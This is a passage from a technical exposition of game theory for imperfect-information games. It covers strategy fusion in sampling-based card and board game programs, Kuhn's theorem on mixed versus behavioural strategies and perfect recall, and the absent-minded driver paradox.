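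Ginsberg then repaired the declarer's play by making the program look for one plan that wins in as many sampled deals as possible. It goes through the deals in order and keeps each one only if a single plan can win in it and in every deal kept so far. It then moves rejected deals forward in the list and tries again. This version solved 163 of the 180 problems, but in ordinary play it beat the old version by only about 0.1 IMPs (the scoring unit of team bridge) per deal. The problems exaggerate the fault because their designers often set them up to reward a player who combines several chances, which seldom matters in ordinary deals. Bridge Master also rearranges the defenders' cards so that a mistaken line of play fails.

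Long and colleagues found a similarly small loss in skat, a three-player game with 32 cards. They compared sampling with a near-equilibrium solution in 3,000 games that were still undecided with three tricks left. Sampling lost 0.42 tournament points per deal in these games. Only about 15% of games are still undecided at that stage, so the average loss over all games is 0.063 points, or 11.3 in a tournament of 180 deals. The standard deviation of a tournament score is 778. These figures cover only the last three tricks, and the full game is too large to measure earlier mistakes in the same way.

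### Test games with adjustable properties

Long and colleagues tested when sampling works by building artificial games in which they could vary three properties. Two players took turns choosing left or right in a tree of depth eight. Each player had eight possible private situations, which made 64 combinations. Every game ended in a win (+1) or a loss (−1). For each setting of the properties, the researchers generated 10,000 trees and played two games on each against an equilibrium player.

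- Leaf correlation is the probability that the last choice makes no difference to the result. Sampling did worst when this was low, probably because it treated every important decision as one it could leave until later.
- Bias is the tendency of the game to favour one player. A strong bias helped sampling slightly.
- The disambiguation factor measures how fast the players learn the hidden facts. Sampling did very well when this was close to 1, since the game soon had almost no hidden information. It lost most at middling values. At low values there was so much luck that even random play lost little.

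Skat and hearts have leaf correlations between 0.8 and almost 1, and every card played narrows down the possible deals. Based on the artificial games, the predicted loss in skat is only about 0.1 points per game against an equilibrium player. Kuhn poker has a leaf correlation of 0.5 and reveals no cards until the end, so it is among the games where sampling does little better than random play.

### Keeping the cards hidden for longer

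A program can reduce strategy fusion by making the player choose the same action in all sampled deals for several moves before the program treats all the cards as visible. Cazenave and Ventos (2019) do this for the declarer in *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*. Their program, αμ, stores the result of each plan as a list with one entry per sampled deal, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the coin game, guessing heads would give [1 0] and guessing tails [0 1]. The program keeps both lists as options but never merges them into [1 1], because merging them would produce strategy fusion.

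On 500 evenly balanced deals with 20 samples per decision, ordinary sampling made its contract 60.2% of the time, compared with 63.0% when looking two declarer moves ahead and 62.0% when looking three ahead. With 40 samples, the figures were 62.4%, 62.4% and 63.2%, respectively. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in a test of 500 deals.

*Optimizing αμ* (Cazenave, Legras and Ventos, 2021) describes a larger test on 10,000 deals in which the declarer had to win all thirteen tricks. When ordinary sampling played the defence, αμ and sampling got different results on 757 deals, and αμ won 55.1% of those, a net gain of about 77 deals. The advantage was larger against defenders who saw every card, as αμ assumes they do, with αμ winning 64.7% of the 467 deals on which results differed. αμ did worse than the former champion program WBridge5 when WBridge5 also defended, winning 42.8%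 of the deals on which they differed. Raising the number of samples from 20 to 320 did not let ordinary sampling catch up with αμ.

Arjonilla and colleagues apply the idea to games in general. Their program samples possible situations, plays d moves from each, and builds a small game with proper information sets from the results. It reveals the hidden information only after those d moves, and then solves the small game with a method that respects the information sets. Ordinary sampling is the case d = 1. They prove that a larger d never increases the number of information states affected by strategy fusion, and that in a finite game a large enough d removes strategy fusion.

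They tested this against ordinary sampling with one second per move, over 500 games per setting. In a small version of Dark Chess, where players see only the opposing pieces they could capture, a program with 100 seconds per move won 45% of its games at d = 1, 65% at d = 2 and 80% at d = 3. Greater depth did not improve results in Battleship or in a trick-taking card game. They attributed this to most observations in those games being public. In the main tests, the program evaluated the positions after d moves by playing on at random. Random moves do not depend on the hidden information, so some of the improvement may come from looking further ahead.

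### One search tree for all the samples

Another fix is to search all the sampled situations in one shared tree, so that the program uses the same statistics to choose a move in every sample. *MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) compared this with separate searches in Phantom Go and Dark Hex, two board games in which players cannot see the opponent's stones. All programs used five sampled boards per move and played 1,500 games against the same set of opponents.

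| Method | Wins in Phantom Go | Wins in Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Separate search of each board | 58.96% | 67.87% |
| Shared tree, boards sampled at random | 76.90% | 60.80% |
| Shared tree, boards selected by a trained network | 88.45% | 82.20% |

The shared tree was a clear improvement in Phantom Go. In Dark Hex, the shared tree alone did slightly worse than separate searches, and it helped only when the program also sampled more plausible boards.

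Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, also found that a search for gin rummy played weakly despite using a shared tree. The search dealt the unseen cards afresh before every simulated game. Against a fixed rule-based expert, it won 10% of its games with 10 simulations per move and 26% with 120. A version that could see the hidden cards won 41% to 85%. Kelidari and colleagues attribute the weak result to strategy fusion, but they ran no test that isolates it from other causes.

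The gap between 26% and 85% is an upper limit on what the hidden cards are worth to this search, because seeing them also removes any strategy fusion. An observation helps a player only if the player can use it to make better choices, and a learning program in the same study gained nothing from the hidden cards. It won 24.7% of its games when Kelidari and colleagues gave it the opponent's hand as an additional input, compared with 25.5% without it.

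Programs still use sampling where sounder methods are too slow. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) applies it to the card game Legends of Code and Magic and acknowledges its defects. A sound search would have to list every situation consistent with the player's record, whereas a sampling program can choose a move after considering only a few of them.

### Where the full history belongs

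The payoff still depends on the full history. In Kuhn poker, for example, nobody can settle a called bet without knowing both cards. A program that simulates the game also needs the full history to determine which moves are legal, what happens next and what each player observes.

Programs can use the full history during training, as long as the strategy they play does not depend on it. Li and colleagues train the network that selects boards by giving it the true board along with other possible ones. During a game, the network receives only the player's record and a set of candidate boards to compare with that record.

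The full history can also help to estimate how good an information state is. If v(h) is the expected payoff from history h, the value of information state s is

V(s) = Σ P(h | s) · v(h),

where the sum runs over the histories in I(s) and P(h | s) is the probability of each, given s. This is correct if v(h) is the payoff when everyone follows a feasible strategy. In the coin game, v is then p for heads and 1 − p for tails, and V is 0.5. If v(h) instead comes from play with everything revealed, it is 1 for both, and the average contains strategy fusion.

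Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Training Neural Networks for Imperfect Information Games by Sampling Information Sets*, train networks on averages of this second, fully revealed kind. They acknowledge that it is easy to construct games in which these averages fail, but the averages take little computation to produce. With a budget of N evaluations, one can make n training examples and estimate each from k sampled histories, where n · k = N.

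## Mixed and behavioural strategies, and when they are equivalent

A player using a mixed strategy draws a complete plan at random before the game starts and then follows it, while a player using a behavioural strategy draws an action at random each time they have to act. In 1953 Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can achieve the same results with either kind of strategy.

### The three kinds of strategy and their sizes

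Let A(s) be the set of actions available at information state s.

- A pure strategy π fixes one action π(s) from A(s) at every information state s where the player acts.
- A mixed strategy μ gives each pure strategy π a probability μ(π), and these probabilities add up to 1. The player draws one pure strategy before play and keeps to it.
- A behavioural strategy σ gives each information state s a probability σ(a | s) for every action a in A(s). The player makes a separate draw at each state, independent of its other draws.

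A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts all the probability on one plan, and also a behavioural strategy that puts all the probability on one action at each information state.

The three kinds differ greatly in size. The table compares Kuhn poker with a version with the same rules but thirteen cards of different ranks. It leaves out the last probability in each distribution, which follows from the others.

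| For each player | Three cards | Thirteen cards |
|---|---|---|
| Information states where the player acts | 6 | 26 |
| Pure strategies | 64 | 67,108,864 |
| Numbers that specify a mixed strategy | 63 | 67,108,863 |
| Numbers that specify a behavioural strategy | 6 | 26 |

Kuhn left out instructions that a plan itself makes irrelevant, which cuts the number of player 1's plans from 64 to 27. With thirteen cards, the same step cuts it from 67 million to 3¹³ = 1,594,323. It does not reduce the number of player 2's plans, because player 2 acts only once in a hand and so cannot rule out any of its own information states.

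The number of plans generally grows exponentially with the size of the tree, but a program can still run at least one standard learning method over all the plans exactly, in time polynomial in the tree's size. Farina notes that researchers long believed the exponential growth made it infeasible to compute with plans directly.

The extra numbers in a mixed strategy describe how choices at different information states are correlated. Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin before the deal. On heads it will bet or call with every card, and on tails it will check or fold with every card. A behavioural strategy can give each of those actions probability 1/2, but it cannot correlate the choices across information states. In a single hand of Kuhn poker the correlation makes no difference, because player 2 holds one card and makes one decision.

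### What perfect recall requires

The exact definition of perfect recall uses the player's experience. For a history h where the player acts, let E(h) be the sequence of information sets at which it has already acted, each paired with the action it took there. The player has perfect recall if

E(h) = E(h′) whenever h and h′ are in the same information set.

For example, "QJ, check, bet" and "QK, check, bet" are in the same information set. In both, player 1 has acted once, by checking at the information set for an opening move with the Queen, so their experience is the same, as the definition requires.

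Perfect recall depends on both the information set and the action in each pair. Suppose player 1 forgets its card after checking, so that its three information sets for the second decision merge into one. All six histories in the merged set contain the same earlier action, a check, but at three different information sets, so player 1 lacks perfect recall. Farina's definition compares only the actions. It gives the same answer if actions at different information sets count as different actions, so that "check with a Jack" and "check with a Queen" have separate names. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, build this naming rule into their model and compare the whole experience.

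A player who keeps a full record of actions and observations meets this definition, because the record before each of its actions is the information state at which it took that action. Two histories with the same record therefore have the same E.

Perfect recall requires less than a full record, because E covers only the moments when the player acts. If player 2 remembers only its latest observation, it has forgotten its card but still meets the definition, because it has made no earlier decisions and so E is empty at all its histories.

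Perfect recall also differs from perfect information, since it concerns only a player's own past rather than everything that has happened. Perfect information implies perfect recall, because an information set with only one history cannot contain two different experiences. The converse is false, since Kuhn poker has perfect recall but not perfect information.

### Kuhn's theorem

Two strategies of a player are equivalent if they give every history the same reach probability, whatever strategies the other players use. The reach probability of a history is the probability that play arrives there. Kuhn's theorem covers finite games:

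If a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy of that player has an equivalent behavioural strategy, and every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy.

Only the player in question needs perfect recall, and its opponents may be as forgetful as they like.

Splitting the reach probability into two factors simplifies the proof. One factor, the own reach, comes from the player's own choices, and the other comes from chance and the other players. Since everyone randomises independently, the second factor is the same whichever kind of strategy the player uses. So it is enough to compare own reaches.

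A plan allows a history if it prescribes every action the player takes in that history. Under a mixed strategy, the own reach of a history is the total probability of the plans that allow it. Under a behavioural strategy, it is the product of the probabilities of the player's actions in the history.

### From behavioural to mixed

To turn a behavioural strategy σ into a mixed one, give each plan the product of the probabilities of all its instructions:

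μ(π) = ∏ σ(π(s) | s),

where the product runs over all the information states at which the player acts.

In equilibrium in Kuhn poker, player 2 randomises at only two of its states, bluffing with the Jack and calling with the Queen, each with probability 1/3. It takes a fixed action at each of the other four states, so only four of its 64 plans have positive probability.

| Plan for player 2 | Weight |
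|---|---|
| Bluff with the Jack and call with the Queen | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 |
| Bluff with the Jack and fold the Queen | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 |
| Check the Jack and call with the Queen | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 |
| Check the Jack and fold the Queen | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 |

The rule works in general. Suppose that on the way to a history h the player acts at the states s₁, …, s_L and chooses a₁, …, a_L. A plan allows h if it prescribes these L actions, whatever it prescribes elsewhere. In the total weight of all such plans, the probabilities at the other states sum to 1, so the total is σ(a₁ | s₁) × … × σ(a_L | s_L), the own reach of h under σ.

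This argument requires the L states to be distinct. If play passed through the same state twice, a behavioural strategy could draw a different action on each visit, which no plan can do. Perfect recall excludes such cases because the player's experience is longer on the second visit than on the first. This direction requires no other condition on the player's memory. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022) point out in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* that Kuhn's own definition of a game ruled out two visits to one information set. Every behavioural strategy in his model therefore has an equivalent mixed one.

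### From mixed to behavioural

The other direction uses division. Let W(s) be the total weight of the plans that allow information state s, and let W(s, a) be the weight of those among them that also choose action a there. The behavioural strategy is

σ(a | s) = W(s, a) / W(s).

Suppose player 1 has a mixed strategy whose plans treat the Jack in three ways. A third of the weight is on plans that bet, half is on plans that check and then fold to a bet, and a sixth is on plans that check and then call. (Calling with a Jack always loses, but the arithmetic is the same for sensible plans.)

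| Player 1's information state | Weight of the plans that allow it | Action | Weight of those that choose the action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, opening move | 1 | Bet | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Jack, after a check and a bet | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | Call | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The probability of a call is 1/4 rather than 1/6 because player 1 faces this decision only after checking. To play the mixed strategy, player 1 can draw a single random number uniformly between 0 and 1, then bet if it is below 1/3, check and fold if it is between 1/3 and 5/6, and check and call if it is higher. If player 1 checks, the number is between 1/3 and 1, and a quarter of that range leads to a call.

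Multiplying the behavioural probabilities gives back the original weights, which confirms the result. Player 1 checks and then calls with probability 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, and checks and then folds with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

The proof needs perfect recall for W(s) to be well defined. A plan allows or rules out individual histories, and several histories can share the information state s. Under perfect recall, the player has made the same earlier choices in all these histories, so the same plans allow each of them and W(s) is a single number. Without perfect recall, the weight could differ from one history to another. The division would then give different probabilities at histories that the player cannot tell apart, which no feasible strategy can do.

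The rest of the proof is a cancellation. Along the path to a history h, the own reach under σ is

W(s₁, a₁)/W(s₁) × W(s₂, a₂)/W(s₂) × … × W(s_L, a_L)/W(s_L).

Every plan allows the player's first decision, so W(s₁) = 1. Only chance and the other players move between the player's consecutive decisions, so the plans that allow s₂ are those that allow s₁ and choose a₁ there. Hence W(s₂) = W(s₁, a₁), and the same holds for each later pair of decisions. Each numerator therefore cancels the next denominator, leaving only W(s_L, a_L). This is the total weight of the plans that allow h, which is h's own reach under the mixed strategy.

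The same division shows how to combine two behavioural strategies. Suppose one strategy always bets with the Jack, and would fold if it ever checked, while another always checks and then calls. A player who chooses between them by tossing a fair coin bets half the time, and checks and then calls the other half. Averaging the two strategies state by state gives a call only probability 1/2, so the player would check and then fold a quarter of the time, which neither strategy ever does. The correct probability of a call is 1, because only the second strategy reaches that decision. Farina explains that expected payoffs are awkward to optimise because they contain products of a behavioural strategy's probabilities. Realisation plans avoid this by storing the products themselves.

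### States that the player's own plans never reach

If no plan with positive weight allows a state s, W(s) is zero and the division is undefined. Foo and Schipper then let the behavioural strategy assign any probabilities to the actions at s, such as equal ones.

The choice cannot affect the result. If W(h) is zero for some history h, reaching h requires the player to take an action that none of its remaining plans prescribe. The division gives the first such action probability zero, so the product for h is zero whatever the strategy does afterwards.

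In some equilibria of Kuhn poker, player 1 always bets the King at the opening move. Player 1 then never faces a bet while holding the King, so strategies that differ only in whether they would fold or call there are equivalent. Equivalent strategies can still give different results after a player's own mistake. If player 1 checked the King by mistake and player 2 bet, player 1 would lose one chip by folding instead of winning two by calling.

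A mixed strategy still determines how the player behaves at states that only the opponent keeps the player from reaching. If player 2 never bets after a check, player 1 never has to answer a bet while holding the Jack. But two-thirds of the weight in the earlier example is on plans that allow this state, so the probability of a call is still 1/4. It must be, because equivalence has to hold against every opponent, including one who bets.

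### What equivalent strategies have in common

Equivalent strategies give the same distribution over terminal histories, whatever strategies the opponents use. They therefore give every player the same probability of each payoff, and so the same expected payoff.

It follows that every finite game with perfect recall has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Replacing each player's mixed strategy with an equivalent behavioural one changes no payoffs, so no player gains a reason to deviate. Without perfect recall, an equilibrium in behavioural strategies may not exist.

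The conversion to a behavioural strategy discards any links between choices that never arise in the same play. Instead of the four plans in the table above, player 2 could use just two, with probability 1/3 on bluffing with the Jack and calling with the Queen, and probability 2/3 on doing neither. Player 2 would still take each action with probability 1/3 when holding the relevant card, so this mixed strategy has the same behavioural equivalent. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is unique as a behavioural strategy, but many mixed strategies correspond to it.

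The lost links can matter when the players play more than one hand. Suppose player 2 draws one of the two plans and keeps it for many hands. Once player 1 has seen player 2 call with the Queen, player 1 knows that player 2 will also bluff with the Jack. If player 2 instead draws a new plan for each hand, the call does not reveal which plan player 2 will use in later hands. Kuhn's theorem applies to a series of hands only if one treats the whole series as a single game, with information states that include the earlier hands.

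### The converse

Kuhn also proved that perfect recall is necessary for mixed and behavioural strategies to be equivalent. As Foo and Schipper report the result, if every decision in a game offers at least two actions and every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural one, then the game has perfect recall. Most textbooks omit this result, as do Kuhn's own lecture notes.

The proof constructs a mixed strategy that no behavioural strategy can match. If perfect recall fails, some information set contains two histories, h and h′, such that the player took a certain action a on the way to h but not on the way to h′. Let c be any action available at the information set. Now take two plans:

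1. The first allows h and chooses something other than c at the information set.
2. The second allows h′ and chooses c there, but does not choose a at the earlier decision, so it rules out h.

A player who draws one of these plans with equal probability sometimes reaches h but never plays c there, but does play c at h′. To match this, a behavioural strategy would have to give c probability zero at h and a positive probability at h′. This is impossible because the two histories share an information set, so c must have the same probability at both. For the player who hides a coin under one of two cups and forgets which one, the two plans are "left, then say left" and "right, then say right".

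*Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* explains the difference in terms of information. When perfect recall fails, a mixed strategy can contain a kind of information that is in neither the information sets nor a behavioural strategy. Adding this information to the information sets restores perfect recall. In the cup example, the plan the player drew still contains the fact that the player has forgotten.

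The proof requires the player to have two actions to choose from at both decisions. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a player must first press a button, with no other action available, and the player later cannot remember whether it pressed the button. The player lacks perfect recall because its experience differs between two cases it cannot tell apart. But mixed and behavioural strategies are still equivalent in this game, because pressing the button was not a choice and so there is no earlier choice for a mixed strategy to correlate with the later one.

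### Games with infinitely many actions

In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer can be any number between 0 and 1, the second player has infinitely many information states, one for each offer. Each of that player's pure strategies is then a function on the whole interval, and it is hard to define a probability distribution over all such functions.

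Aumann (1964), in *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games*, extended Kuhn's theorem to games of this kind. In his definition of a mixed strategy, an outside random draw determines which plan the player follows, much as the single random number does in the Jack example. Heymann and colleagues use the same idea, attaching a separate random number between 0 and 1 to each of a player's decisions. In a mixed strategy, every decision may depend on all the player's random numbers. In a behavioural strategy, each decision depends only on its own number, and in a pure strategy it depends on none.

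Infinite games also need some restrictions on strategies. The second player might accept only the offers in a certain set, but some sets of numbers are so irregular that they have no well-defined probability. If the player used one of these sets, the expected payoff would be undefined. Heymann and colleagues exclude such strategies by requiring a strategy to be measurable, meaning that the events it reacts to all have probabilities.

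The division in Kuhn's proof also fails. If a player picks a number at random from an interval and later has to act again, each number has probability zero, so W(s) is zero at every later state. Heymann and colleagues replace the ratio with a conditional probability distribution, which is still well defined here, and then replace mixed choices with behavioural ones one decision at a time.

### A version without a tree

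Heymann and colleagues also use a model without a game tree, the product form, which comes from work by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen in 1971. It assigns each decision to a separate agent, and one player may control several agents. A configuration lists the state of chance and the action of every agent, and each agent's information specifies which configurations it can tell apart. Any order of moves has to follow from this information, since an agent who knows another's action must act after it.

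Without a tree, a set of strategies might lead to no outcome or to several. The model therefore requires that each combination of strategies, together with each state of chance, determine exactly one configuration. A game can meet this requirement and still be impossible to play. In an example from the paper, Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a table with their eyes closed, and each reaches out a hand to the left or to the right. If two hands touch, the third person hears a clap and can react. Every combination of strategies has exactly one consistent outcome, but each person's choice may depend on what the other two do, so nobody can go first.

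A player has perfect recall in this model if its agents can be ordered so that each one knows everything its predecessors knew and did. The order may vary from one configuration to another. If two agents of the same player, Alice and Bob, act simultaneously, the player lacks perfect recall because neither agent knows what the other has done. Heymann and colleagues prove that a player with perfect recall always makes its decisions in a definite order in time.

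Heymann and colleagues' version of Kuhn's theorem allows infinite sets of actions but only finitely many decisions by the player. Aumann's version allows an infinite sequence of decisions but fixes their order in advance. Heymann and colleagues also prove a converse, which requires every agent to have at least two actions and the player's decisions to have a consistent order. In finite games, the converse's condition is exactly the failure of perfect recall. In infinite games the two differ slightly, because an agent's information may determine the past in a way that is not measurable.

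*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) adds a kind of strategy between mixed and behavioural strategies. Each agent draws a complete plan for its own decision, independently of the player's other agents. In Kuhn poker, player 1 would draw one plan for the opening move with each card and another for the answer to a bet. Under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent of this kind. In a finite game, converting the mixed strategy to a behavioural one and then back to a mixed one by the product rule gives such an equivalent, because the rule makes all the draws independent.

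### Players who are unaware of some actions

A player in Kuhn poker does not know which card the opponent holds but knows which cards are possible. Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to players who are unaware of some possibilities, meaning that they have no conception of them. The model uses several trees instead of one. The largest contains everything that can happen, and the smaller ones leave out some actions. A player's information set may lie in a smaller tree than the one containing the history that has actually occurred.

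Such a player cannot make a complete plan before the game, because it may discover new actions during play. Foo and Schipper therefore treat a mixed strategy mainly as a conjecture about how the player will act. They prove that every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behavioural strategy if the player has perfect recall and satisfies nondelusion. Nondelusion requires the player's information set to contain a copy of the actual history, reduced to the actions the player is aware of.

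One of their examples shows why perfect recall is not enough. Ann can play left, middle or right, but Bob has no conception of right. If Ann plays middle, Bob chooses a or b, and after b he also chooses between a′ and b′. If Ann plays right, Bob goes straight to the choice between a′ and b′. Since he cannot imagine any other way of getting there, he believes that Ann played middle and that he chose b.

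Suppose Bob follows "a and a′" or "b and b′" with equal probability. After middle, only the second plan reaches the second choice, so an equivalent behavioural strategy must choose b′ there with certainty. After right, both plans reach it, so the strategy must choose b′ with probability 1/2. No behavioural strategy can do both, because Bob has the same information set in both cases. The problem is that he remembers an action he never took, not that he has forgotten anything.

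The converse needs an even stronger condition, that a player's awareness stays constant along every path of play. Without it, a game can violate perfect recall at a point that no strategy reaches. In another example, a player would become aware of two actions only after taking one of them, and would then not remember which one it took. This never happens, because the player cannot deliberately take an action it has never conceived of. Every mixed strategy in this game has an equivalent behavioural one, even though the game lacks perfect recall.

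## What changes when a player forgets

The information sets of a player with imperfect recall reflect only the part of its record that it still remembers. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) uses a result that splits perfect recall into three independent properties: players remember what they did, they remember what they knew, and they can tell past, present and future apart. Losing any one of these breaks the equivalence in Kuhn's theorem, but the consequences depend on which one is lost.

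### A player who forgets its own choice

In the cup example, a player chooses left or right, forgets which, and then chooses left or right again. A mixed strategy that puts probability 1/2 on "left, left" and 1/2 on "right, right" always makes the two choices match. A behavioural strategy goes left with some probability p at the first decision and q at the second. To give the same results, it would have to satisfy

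pq = 1/2, (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 and p(1 − q) = 0.

The last equation holds only if p = 0 or q = 1. If p = 0, then pq is zero, and if q = 1, then (1 − p)(1 − q) is zero, so no behavioural strategy can match the mixed one.

This matters when there is an opponent. Let player 2 guess "left" or "right" without seeing anything, and let player 1 win one chip from player 2 if player 1's two choices match and the guess is wrong. Otherwise nobody pays. The mixed strategy wins half a chip on average whatever player 2 guesses. A behavioural strategy wins an average of pq against the guess "right" and (1 − p)(1 − q) against "left". The product of the two is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so at least one of them is 1/4 or less. A behavioural strategy can therefore guarantee an average of at most a quarter of a chip, which player 1 achieves by choosing left and right with equal probability both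 times.

### Two partners as one player

The same tree describes two partners who share a payoff and cannot communicate. One partner chooses first, and the other then chooses without seeing the first choice. Kuhn read bridge this way, as a two-player game in which each player is a pair of partners. Such a player forgets its cards whenever the turn passes between partners, although neither person has forgotten anything. In 1957 the mathematician John Isbell gave a similar reading, in which the player is an organisation that issues instructions to its agents.

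In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that, for a team, a mixed strategy corresponds to partners who coordinate before play, for example by tossing a coin together and agreeing on a plan. With a behavioural strategy, each partner randomises alone. In the guessing game, the joint coin toss doubles what the partners can guarantee.

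A mixed strategy is harder to justify for a single forgetful person, who must remember which randomly drawn plan they are following while forgetting what they did under it. For this reason, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) prefer behavioural strategies in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*.

### Kuhn poker with a forgotten card

Now suppose player 1 forgets its card after checking. Player 1 is then equivalent to a partnership in which one partner sees the card and opens, and the other answers any bet without ever seeing it. The table shows the highest average payoff player 1 can guarantee.

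| Player 1's memory and strategy | Guaranteed payoff per hand |
|---|---|
| Remembers its card | −1/18 |
| Forgets its card, mixed strategy | −1/12 |
| Forgets its card, behavioural strategy | −1/9 |

Under the best behavioural strategy, Player 1 always bets with a Queen or King, bets with a Jack one-third of the time, and folds if it checks and then faces a bet. It checks only with a Jack, so it does not need to remember its card, but it loses money by betting every Queen.

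One of the best mixed strategies draws from three plans:

| Probability | With the Jack | With the Queen | With the King | After a check and a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Bet | Check | Bet | Call |
| 1/2 | Check | Bet | Bet | Fold |
| 1/6 | Check | Check | Bet | Fold |

Under the calling plan, player 1 checks only with the Queen. If player 1 remembers drawing that plan and now faces a bet, it can infer that it holds the Queen, even if it has forgotten the card. Under the plan drawn with probability 1/6, the card could be either the Jack or the Queen, so remembering the plan recovers only some of the lost information. Player 2 can limit player 1's expected payoff to −1/12 by bluffing half the time with the Jack after a check and calling half of all bets with the Queen.

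This version of Kuhn poker has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. In such an equilibrium, player 1 would earn at least −1/12, because against any strategy of player 2 at least one of the three plans earns that much, and a pure plan is also a behavioural strategy. But player 1 would also earn at most −1/9, which is less than −1/12, because player 2 has a reply to every behavioural strategy that limits player 1 to at most −1/9. An equilibrium in mixed strategies still exists, since Nash's theorem does not require perfect recall.

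Isbell and Kuhn already knew that equilibria can disappear in this way. The usual example now is a two-player zero-sum game that Wichardt published in 2008. Zheng and colleagues reproduce its game tree.

### The absent-minded driver

A player is absent-minded if one play of the game can pass through the same information set more than once. The player then cannot tell whether it has already acted there. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) illustrate this in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* with a driver who sits in a bar planning his trip home by highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

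He has only two pure plans. "Always exit" earns 0 and "always continue" earns 1, so no mixture of them earns more than 1. If he instead randomises at each junction and continues with probability p, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each junction gives 5/4. To get home, the driver must continue at one junction and exit at the other, which no pure plan can do because both junctions belong to the same information set. A behavioural strategy can therefore achieve what no mixed strategy can, whereas in the guessing game the reverse was true.

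Isbell proved that a lone player benefits from randomising only if it is absent-minded. Without absent-mindedness, a play visits each information set at most once. If the player's probabilities elsewhere stay fixed, the expected payoff is then linear in the probabilities at that set. The player can therefore move all the probability to the best action without lowering the payoff, and repeating this at every set produces a pure plan that is at least as good. The driver's payoff contains p², so the argument does not apply to him.

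### Whether the best plan changes at a junction

Piccione and Rubinstein argue that the driver's best plan changes once he is on the road. If he cannot randomise, the best plan he can make in the bar is to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, because his plan takes him through both. Exiting now seems to be worth 2 on average, more than the motel is worth. Yet he has learnt nothing, since he always knew he would reach a junction, and his preferences have not changed.

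Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, 3/5 of the junctions he stands at are therefore first junctions. Suppose he can now choose a new p for this junction and any later one. His expected payoff is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. Changing to 1/3 would raise it from 1.6 to 1.8. The only plan that he would not want to change in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, but from the bar that plan is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19.

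Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver considers different things in the bar and on the road, but deny that this leads to any inconsistency. A driver at one junction can decide only what he does there. He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed, and he knows that he will reason in the same way at both. With the other junction fixed at 2/3, the calculation is as follows:

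| Choice now | At the first junction (3/5) | At the second junction (2/5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

Both choices are worth the same, so the driver has no reason to abandon his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal behavioural strategy passes the same test, but some strategies that pass are not optimal. Suppose the player who forgets its own first choice earns 2 for "right, right", 1 for "left, left" and 0 otherwise. "Left, left" is not optimal, but it passes the test because changing either choice alone reduces the payoff to 0.

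In a later reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call this treatment of the other junction plausible but see no reason why it must be the only one. If a driver changes his mind now, that is some evidence that he would do the same in identical circumstances later. Also, if the driver cannot randomise, neither of his possible plans passes the test. If he plans always to continue, exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he plans always to exit, he must be at the first junction, and continuing would be worth 4 because he would exit at the next one.

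The reply by Aumann and colleagues also depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. The figure of 3/5 comes from counting junctions over many trips. He could instead divide the probability of each complete trip equally among the junctions on it. With p = 2/3, he would then believe he was at the first junction with probability 2/3. Continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would want to abandon the plan after all.

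Piccione and Rubinstein do not settle on one rule for beliefs, but they point out that dividing trips equally can lose money. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a trip has one junction or two identical ones, and the driver always continues. At every junction someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if the trip has one junction and costs $1 if it has two. If he divides trips equally, he gives each case probability 1/2 and accepts. On half his trips he wins $1.10, and on the other half he accepts twice and loses $2, so he loses an average of 45 cents per trip. A driver who counts junctions gives the one-junction trip probability 1/3 and refuses.

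Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that in a properly formulated decision problem, no play passes through the same information set twice. His version replaces the driver with two agents, and chance decides which of them acts first. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues, which gives an average payoff of 2. The driver could never achieve that average. Gilboa's game has the same structure as the coin game whose moves cannot be given consistent times, since each agent may act before or after the other.

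The original problem cannot be timed either, because both junctions would need the same time, but the second comes later than the first. A driver with a watch and a rough idea of the distance could tell the junctions apart, and so would not be absent-minded.

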